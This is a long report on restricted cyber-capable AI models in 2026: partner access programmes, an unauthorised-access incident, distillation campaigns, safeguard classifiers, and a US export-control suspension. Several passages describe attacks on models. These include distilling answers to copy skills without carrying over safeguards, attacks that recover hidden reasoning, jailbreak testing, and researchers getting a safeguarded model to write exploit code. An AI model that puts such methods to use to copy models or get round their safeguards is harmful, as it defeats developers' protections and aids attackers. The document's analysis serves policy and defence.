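It would also help to know whether the route was open before 7 April. Mythos may have been available at a guessable address for weeks while evaluators tested it. In that case Glasswing did not create the route, although the announcement may have prompted people to look for it. If the address started working only because Anthropic had set up the model for its partners, the sharing programme contributed to the leak even though no partner did anything wrong.

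Anthropic's records of who else used Mythos without approval would be the most useful evidence. If strangers had been using the accounts of several Glasswing partners, that would support Lindner's view that unauthorised use was "bound to happen", whatever had happened at the contractor. That view would look too strong if a careful search found no such use, even though 200 organisations had had access for months. The search would have to look for people who behave like ordinary users, because the Discord group says it went unnoticed by doing so.

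## Copying a model by collecting its answers

If the Discord group really asked Mythos only for things like simple websites, the answers it saved would be of little use to anyone else. But a rival AI developer with a large enough collection of answers could train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. This requires only someone with working access who saves the model's answers, not stolen weights or a break-in.

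To copy a skill such as fixing faulty code, the collector sends many prompts about it to one model, called the teacher, and trains another model, called the student, to answer them in a similar way. The collector can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to earn better grades. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, a small student can learn a large teacher's skills with minimal loss of performance.

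Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling someone else's model isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones, as Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* notes. The distilled model runs on the machines of whoever collected the answers, so the original model's developer can't switch it off, much as Meta couldn't switch off copies of LLaMA.

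### How much ability carries over

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for a lot of computing power (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). But it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model. Safeguards generally don't carry over, because many of them are filters and monitoring outside the original model, and a collector has little reason to train the smaller model to refuse requests.

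In an internal study, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026), OpenAI tested how well cyber skills transfer between models. It trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers, which developers usually hide from customers. The other's contained only the final answers, reasoning summaries and record of tool use that a customer sees.

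After the first round of training, the copy that had seen the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After both copies had further training, that copy was ahead only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI takes this as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of attack skills. The result also suggests that hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, since a copy can do well without it. The comparison measures what the exact reasoning adds, not how close either copy came to the original model.

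The teacher's work in this study was defensive, but OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless answers may pick up skills that also help with attacks. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous cyber or biological work even when the collected answers contain little about either. Both companies have an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. If they are right, though, a filter that blocks requests for attack code won't stop a collector's model from learning some of the skills needed to write it.

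A small collection of answers can be enough for a narrow purpose. Mediafax describes a 2024 study in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. The campaigns that American developers complain about are thousands of times larger and aim to copy much broader abilities.

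### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer). It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

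Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in who was behind each campaign. It relied on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

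This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. The company also competes with the developers it accused, and it used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. OpenAI followed in September with a similar accusation, linking part of a campaign against its models to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence either.

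Anthropic's later counts are much higher. In June it told two US senators that users linked to Alibaba had made over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers. The figures below cover different periods, so they don't give a reliable ranking.

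| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
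| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

Nobody outside these companies knows how much the collected answers improved the Chinese models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sceptical in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, judging the effect of the February campaigns very mixed and DeepSeek's use of Claude quite small. That judgement was reasonable for 150,000 exchanges, but it is less convincing for the 12 million that Anthropic later counted in two weeks.

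#### How the accused responded

The three developers named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published, and Fox News received no replies. In October, Zhipu did not immediately answer a request from Reuters. Several leading Chinese developers dispute the general claim that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. People in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs.

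China's Commerce Ministry responded more directly on 27 July, saying that the American accusations lacked a factual and legal basis and that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The second claim may have some basis. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Even if that is true, it does not affect whether the accounts Anthropic found were fraudulent.

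### The October defences and their effect

On 12 October Anthropic announced new defences in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Most of them protect Claude's reasoning, which the company considers the most valuable material for training a student model. Anthropic restricted moving stored reasoning between accounts and added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. It also bans persistent offenders, limits their use and charges for some blocked requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company gave up significant revenue by refusing distillation traffic.

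Anthropic says "early evidence" suggests that distillers now harvest about 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens (fragments of words) they extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This is the company's own estimate from its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no one has independently audited it and that distillers may have moved to other suppliers. The estimate also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to notice.

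Distillers can still save a model's ordinary answers even when the reasoning they extract falls by 99%, so what a student model can learn does not fall by the same amount. In OpenAI's study, the student trained on ordinary answers sometimes outperformed the one trained on extracted reasoning.

In a controlled test, OpenAI ran automated attacks designed to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request. On average, 54% succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a clearer measurement than Anthropic's estimate, but it covers only the attacks OpenAI tried.

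In November, comments from China suggested that the defences were working. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr quoted a researcher at a large technology company who said that useful data his team used to get in one attempt might now take ten. Someone else in the AI data business thought the defences might affect Chinese models more than the chip restrictions do. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究：對中國影響比想像中大 研究員指取數據或需試 10 次* (2026) repeats both remarks and notes that the original article has since disappeared. The researcher's estimate roughly matches the low end of Anthropic's claim, but it is one unnamed person's impression.

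Some of the collection may have moved from one company's models to another's. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest models. If so, a company's defences protect that company more than they slow China down.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models, now three to six months behind the best American ones, could fall nine months behind. This forecast combines the effects of the defences and of tighter limits on renting advanced chips. Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because of the chip limits, so slower Chinese progress would not by itself show that the October defences worked.

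### What this means for restricted models

No public case of distillation appears to involve a partner approved to use a restricted model. Anthropic wrote in September that all the campaigns it had found targeted models on general release, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is mildly reassuring, but the Discord group seems to have used Mythos for two weeks without Anthropic noticing.

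Collection should be easier to spot when a model has few users. Anthropic knows who the 200 or so Glasswing organisations are and roughly what each wants the model for, whereas with its public models it has to find patterns across thousands of accounts held under false names. If a bank's security team began asking for thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, Anthropic could ask the bank why. Resellers also can't keep opening new accounts to replace lost ones.

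Distillers might still gain access to a restricted model through a real partner. Anthropic says they often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, and a partner's key would work just as well. Vetting can also fail. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on security research programmes, which it listed among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A trusted-access programme for cyber models is open to similar applicants.

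The usual signs of copying may be less useful with a cyber model. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts about a narrow skill, but a partner that checks all its software for flaws will produce the same pattern through legitimate work. If the partner is exempt from data retention, the developer also has no past prompts to examine once it becomes suspicious.

The developer sees even less when a partner builds the model into its own product. All the customers' prompts then arrive through the partner's account, so the developer depends on the partner to notice when a customer is collecting answers. Companies that relay prompts and answers between users and the developer can also keep copies. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and that these came from people who had used Claude through other companies' applications and routing services.

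At least one of the newer defences covers the Mythos line. According to an Anthropic help page, only the account that created a piece of Mythos 5.2's reasoning, or a linked account, can read it. A transcript that leaks from a partner therefore shouldn't expose the reasoning, but its answers remain readable.

A rival may not need the restricted model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's best model on general release, before releasing its own GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to another American company's top model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence later assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable model with freely available weights, The Tribune reports. How much of that ability came from distillation is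 uncertain, but if a substantial part did, defenders can lose lead time through models that were never restricted, even if every partner keeps the restricted one safe.

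## How access to restricted cyber models widened in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both widened access to their cyber models during 2026, despite the April leak and the campaigns to copy their public models. Anthropic began in April with about 50 partners and had named about 150 more by 2 June. A week later it released a version of its newest Mythos model with safeguards to everyone. OpenAI gave more people access from the start but limited its most permissive models to a smaller group.

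### Project Glasswing from April to June

By late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which about 50 already had. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays reports from Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence agency, was already using Mythos.

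Anthropic rejected the second objection, about compute. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more partners. The officials' doubt had some basis, since Anthropic was considering a new fundraising round partly to pay for running Mythos at scale, according to The Next Web. Their worry about misuse came only a week after the Discord group's use of Mythos became public.

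On 12 May US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Three weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access, and Katayama said that her government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*).

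The expansion was about twice the size of the one the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but neither side seems to have explained publicly why the government changed its position. Bessent's promise suggests that officials had by then gained some say in choosing partners.

The first partners were mostly large American technology and finance companies. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, many of which maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

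#### How many partners there were

Press reports give different totals for Glasswing, mostly because they count different things. The figure of 120 refers to the plan that the White House opposed, which Anthropic never carried out in that form.

Anthropic had selected about 200 organisations in total, but each of the 150 new ones had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model. Some may have waited weeks for access, and some may never have qualified.

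Fewer organisations had access at the end of June, after Anthropic had suspended Mythos 5 under a US export-control order. When the government allowed a partial return on 26 June, more than 100 organisations regained access, according to a Reuters report relayed in LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). All of them were American. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of the other partners, so the lower number doesn't mean that half had dropped out.

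### The general release of Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic also said that it wanted to make Mythos-level capabilities generally available, but that this would require highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) said that the company's safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and did not mention its statement from the week before.

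Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received on the same day. They differ in their safeguards, mainly a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each request. If a classifier detects that a request to Fable 5 is about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits.

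Fable 5 gave the public a stronger model for most kinds of work but little extra hacking ability, as long as its classifiers hold. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) slightly overstates the limits in its headline, since Anthropic later said that it does not try to block all security work. Fable 5 is allowed to help users write secure code and to look for flaws that other widely available models could find. Anthropic tries to block exploit writing, break-ins and the search for flaws that only top experts or a Mythos-class model would find.

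#### What changed in a week

Most of the work on the safeguards probably took place before 2 June. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Some of this testing must have been under way or about to start when Anthropic said that nobody had good enough safeguards.

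The clearest change is in the standard Anthropic applied. On 2 June it said the hard part was making safeguards "both strong and precise enough". A week later it released safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise. A developer can make almost any filter stronger by letting it block more harmless requests, and Anthropic deliberately did this, accepting more false alarms than in any earlier launch. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to the weaker model. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

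Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for releasing Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

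The filing can't explain the change by itself, since Anthropic had probably already filed when it made its cautious statement on 2 June. Perhaps the company expected to release Fable 5 soon but didn't want to claim success before it finished the last tests. It has published nothing that points to a technical breakthrough in those seven days.

The safeguards performed well but imperfectly in outside tests. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their findings led to the June suspension. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same things. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but that causes even more false alarms in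 ordinary programming.

By September, Anthropic had slightly reduced the false alarms. It said Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but needed a wide margin of caution because its cyber skills were better than Fable 5's.

### OpenAI's route

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which users who verify their identity meet fewer refusals when they do security work. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can look for flaws in a compiled program without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

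The contrast with Anthropic's 50 partners is easy to overstate, because most of the thousands given access by OpenAI received its existing models with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went to a limited number of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, as OpenAI explained in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

Three weeks later OpenAI began a limited preview of a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people who defend critical infrastructure. By then OpenAI had three levels of access, which are described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

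| Level | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Checking code, ranking flaws by urgency, analysing malware, testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller set of partners, with stronger verification | Authorised mock attacks on systems, to prove that a flaw is exploitable |

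OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. A stolen partner login would therefore give a thief roughly what a good jailbreak of the public model would. In April, a stolen login for Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have given a thief more, because the public had no version of that model to jailbreak. On 9 June, Anthropic also began offering one underlying model with different safeguards for different users.

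OpenAI also tightened some rules as it widened access. From 1 June, individuals with access to its most permissive models had to use a phishing-resistant login method. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing, so OpenAI was relying on their word. OpenAI also warned that partners who wanted it to keep no record of their prompts, or who used its models through another company's platform, might face limits.

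In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had passed to the authorities, LB.ua reports.

### Governments and alliances as partners

By the end of the year, OpenAI was supplying cyber models to several European governments and to NATO through its Daybreak programme. The recipients OpenAI lists include the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in the software behind civilian services. Ukraine clearly needs this help, but any system the ministry uses is an obvious target for Russian intelligence.

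The number of partners is a poor guide to the number of people with access, as the NATO case shows. OpenAI deals with one body, NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which uses models to help multinational teams protect the alliance's networks. NATO has used up to 300 billion input and output tokens in a month. OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise in which participants used Daybreak to build and run AI agents for cyber operations.

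Anthropic also widened government access to its models. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September. That month Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said at a conference that she wanted the US government and its Five Eyes partners to have all of the company's tools, and that Mythos would become available on classified systems. But according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, she also said that some organisations "are not yet prepared to have the full capabilities" and recommended that they start slowly.

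On 30 November Anthropic made its restricted model Mythos 5.2 available on AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud built for US government work (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). The safeguarded public model, Fable 5.1, had been there since 1 September, according to AWS (2026). Security teams in the US public sector can apply for Mythos 5.2 but must pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and meet further conditions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026) reports that US citizens run GovCloud day to day and that approved customers may use the model on work covered by American arms-export rules. The release gave more government users access to Mythos, but on machines with tighter controls than an ordinary cloud service.

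### What partners found and fixed

Some of Anthropic's early partners reported finding at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, the largest published figure. The partners verified the flaws themselves, and no independent body has audited the number. Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many the partners have fixed, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The total therefore can't be compared directly with the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic reported by June, which included only those of high or critical severity.

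The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, spread over 138 collections of code, in 12 days. The firm estimates that a larger team would previously have needed months. If that estimate is fair, this is good evidence that the model speeds up the search for flaws, but it doesn't show how long the repairs took.

OpenAI reported in April that its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The figure counts repairs, which matter more to the software's users than the number of flaws found. But the product predates GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the repairs are weak evidence of the value of restricted models.

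Public agencies in Europe have reported far fewer flaws, and their counts are easier to check. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found six in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already seen, so attackers had found at least some of the flaws before it did.

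In November ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, described a review in which several AI models searched 27 software projects for flaws. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws that the models reported and confirmed 95% of them, according to OpenAI. The result is encouraging because false alarms had been a common complaint about automated searches, but it covers only the reports that maintainers had assessed.

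#### Why the lists are sensitive

Anthropic said in June that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Until they are patched, each partner holds a list of exploitable flaws from which its staff have already removed the false alarms, so anyone who stole the list would not have to do that work.

A capable model can also quickly turn an entry on a partner's list into an exploit. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The flaw had already been disclosed, so the model started with roughly the kind of information such a list contains.

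Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch for it, which puts anyone who has not installed the patch at risk. When a flaw has no patch, users have nothing to install and may not know that they need to protect themselves. Minor flaws can also matter, because an attacker may be able to chain several of them into a serious break-in.

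Some governments want early information about software flaws as well as access to the models. In the autumn, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that Japan would ask American AI companies for this information. Early warning would let Japan protect important systems before a patch exists, without requiring anyone to share a restricted model. It would also create another copy of the information that someone could steal.

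### A small circle or a wide one

People who want to limit access to a small group argue that an early leak could use up the lead time before other companies have similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) make their best argument about repairs. In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, they warn that new flaws could be found faster than developers can fix them. Patches need careful testing because a bad one can do great damage, as when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. If a program's maintainers are already months behind, giving ten more organisations a tool that finds flaws in it mostly adds to the backlog, and also creates ten more lists of flaws that could be stolen.

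OpenAI argues for wider access on the grounds that attackers are already experimenting with AI, and that people can get much stronger results from existing models by giving them more computing time. In its view, defenders without access are therefore in danger now, whether or not the newest model stays secret. OpenAI also objects to the idea that an AI company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants clear criteria such as identity checks instead. OpenAI benefits from this view because it sells access, but the objection is fair, since a regional hospital that wasn't on Anthropic's list in April had no obvious way to argue that it should be.

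Anthropic also thinks access should eventually be much wider. It said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, compared with the two hundred partners that have access.

Ee and Kraprayoon support restricting access for a time but warn that the time is wasted if the tools never reach hospitals, water companies and ports. They write that models with freely available weights will keep improving anyway, and that restrictions by American companies do not slow a hostile state that builds its own model. They add that restriction delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

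They don't think more accounts would solve this. A water company may have nobody who can supervise the model or install a patch without interrupting the supply. They want governments to identify the most exposed organisations, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to help. They also suggest adding the models to services that cloud and security companies already sell, which would reach many organisations at once.

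That last idea could avoid part of the disagreement, because a thousand hospitals could benefit without a thousand new logins to a restricted model. But the security company in the middle would then hold lists of flaws in all its customers' systems. This would replace many small risks with one large one, which is probably worthwhile only if the company has excellent security.

The case for adding a partner is strongest when the partner maintains software that many others rely on and has the staff to fix flaws quickly. Many of the organisations that Anthropic added in June maintain such software. It is harder to tell whether they have the staff, because Anthropic publishes how many flaws its partners find but not how many they fix. There is a good case for adding similar partners if most of the 129,000 flaws are now patched, but if most are still open, more people to write and test patches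 would probably do more good than giving more people access to Mythos.

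## The US suspension of Mythos 5 and the lists of approved partners

Until June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners, although the White House had objected to one of Anthropic's plans to add partners. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to choose partners together with the government. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users.

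### The executive order of 2 June

The order concerns "covered frontier models", models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials set the threshold through a classified testing process, according to the Federal Register text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so the public can't know what it is. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.

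If the model does count, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This adds a first stage to a staged release, in which the government sees the model before any bank or software company. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

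Developers and the government then select the trusted partners together, but the order does not define "trusted partner". It gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A separate clause directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate". If officials acted on that clause, they could widen access far beyond Anthropic's 200 or so organisations. The order does not mention allied governments.

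Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for AI models. But it leaves each department's existing legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The export order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Commerce Department acted after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for something. Just Security, a publication on national security law, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips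 and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence. But the firm says that using those grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, is unprecedented.

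The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens a controlled technical file, the law can treat this as sending the file to Canada. The letter therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

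Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cited Bloomberg. Anthropic could see that a prompt came from an American bank's account, for example, but not the nationality of the engineer who sent it. Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down for all customers.

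Andrew Reddie, who studies security policy at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order more visible, but a cautious company with so little time and facing possible criminal penalties would probably have done the same without a political motive.

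Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying with the directive but disagreed with it. It argued that if the government recalled models over narrow flaws in their safeguards, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new ones. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was fair, transparent and set out in law.

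#### Is using a model an export?

For years, Commerce had treated remote access to hosted software as outside its export rules. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

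The government's best reply is that a foreign company could distil Mythos, so letting it use the model may in effect hand over some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

The same essay says that access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology. The department would therefore have a stronger case if a developer wanted to install a model on a foreign ministry's own computers. That distinction fits the risk of theft fairly well but the risk of misuse less well, because a hostile spy with a working login can do a lot of damage without seeing the weights.

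No court appears to have settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the need for a ruling. Members of Congress had raised questions about this new use of export powers in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

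Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need their approval. This makes the letters faster to issue, which matters in an emergency, but leaves fewer people to catch mistakes.

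### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The government had restricted access by nationality two weeks earlier, but it now did so by employer, and Americans at unlisted organisations had no access.

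The second letter did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, some organisations had access to the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody had access to the version meant for the public. This makes sense if officials had lost some confidence in the safeguards and trusted the vetting of partners more than they trusted the safeguards.

Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

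| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | Any customer |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 listed US organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting | Any customer |

According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research.

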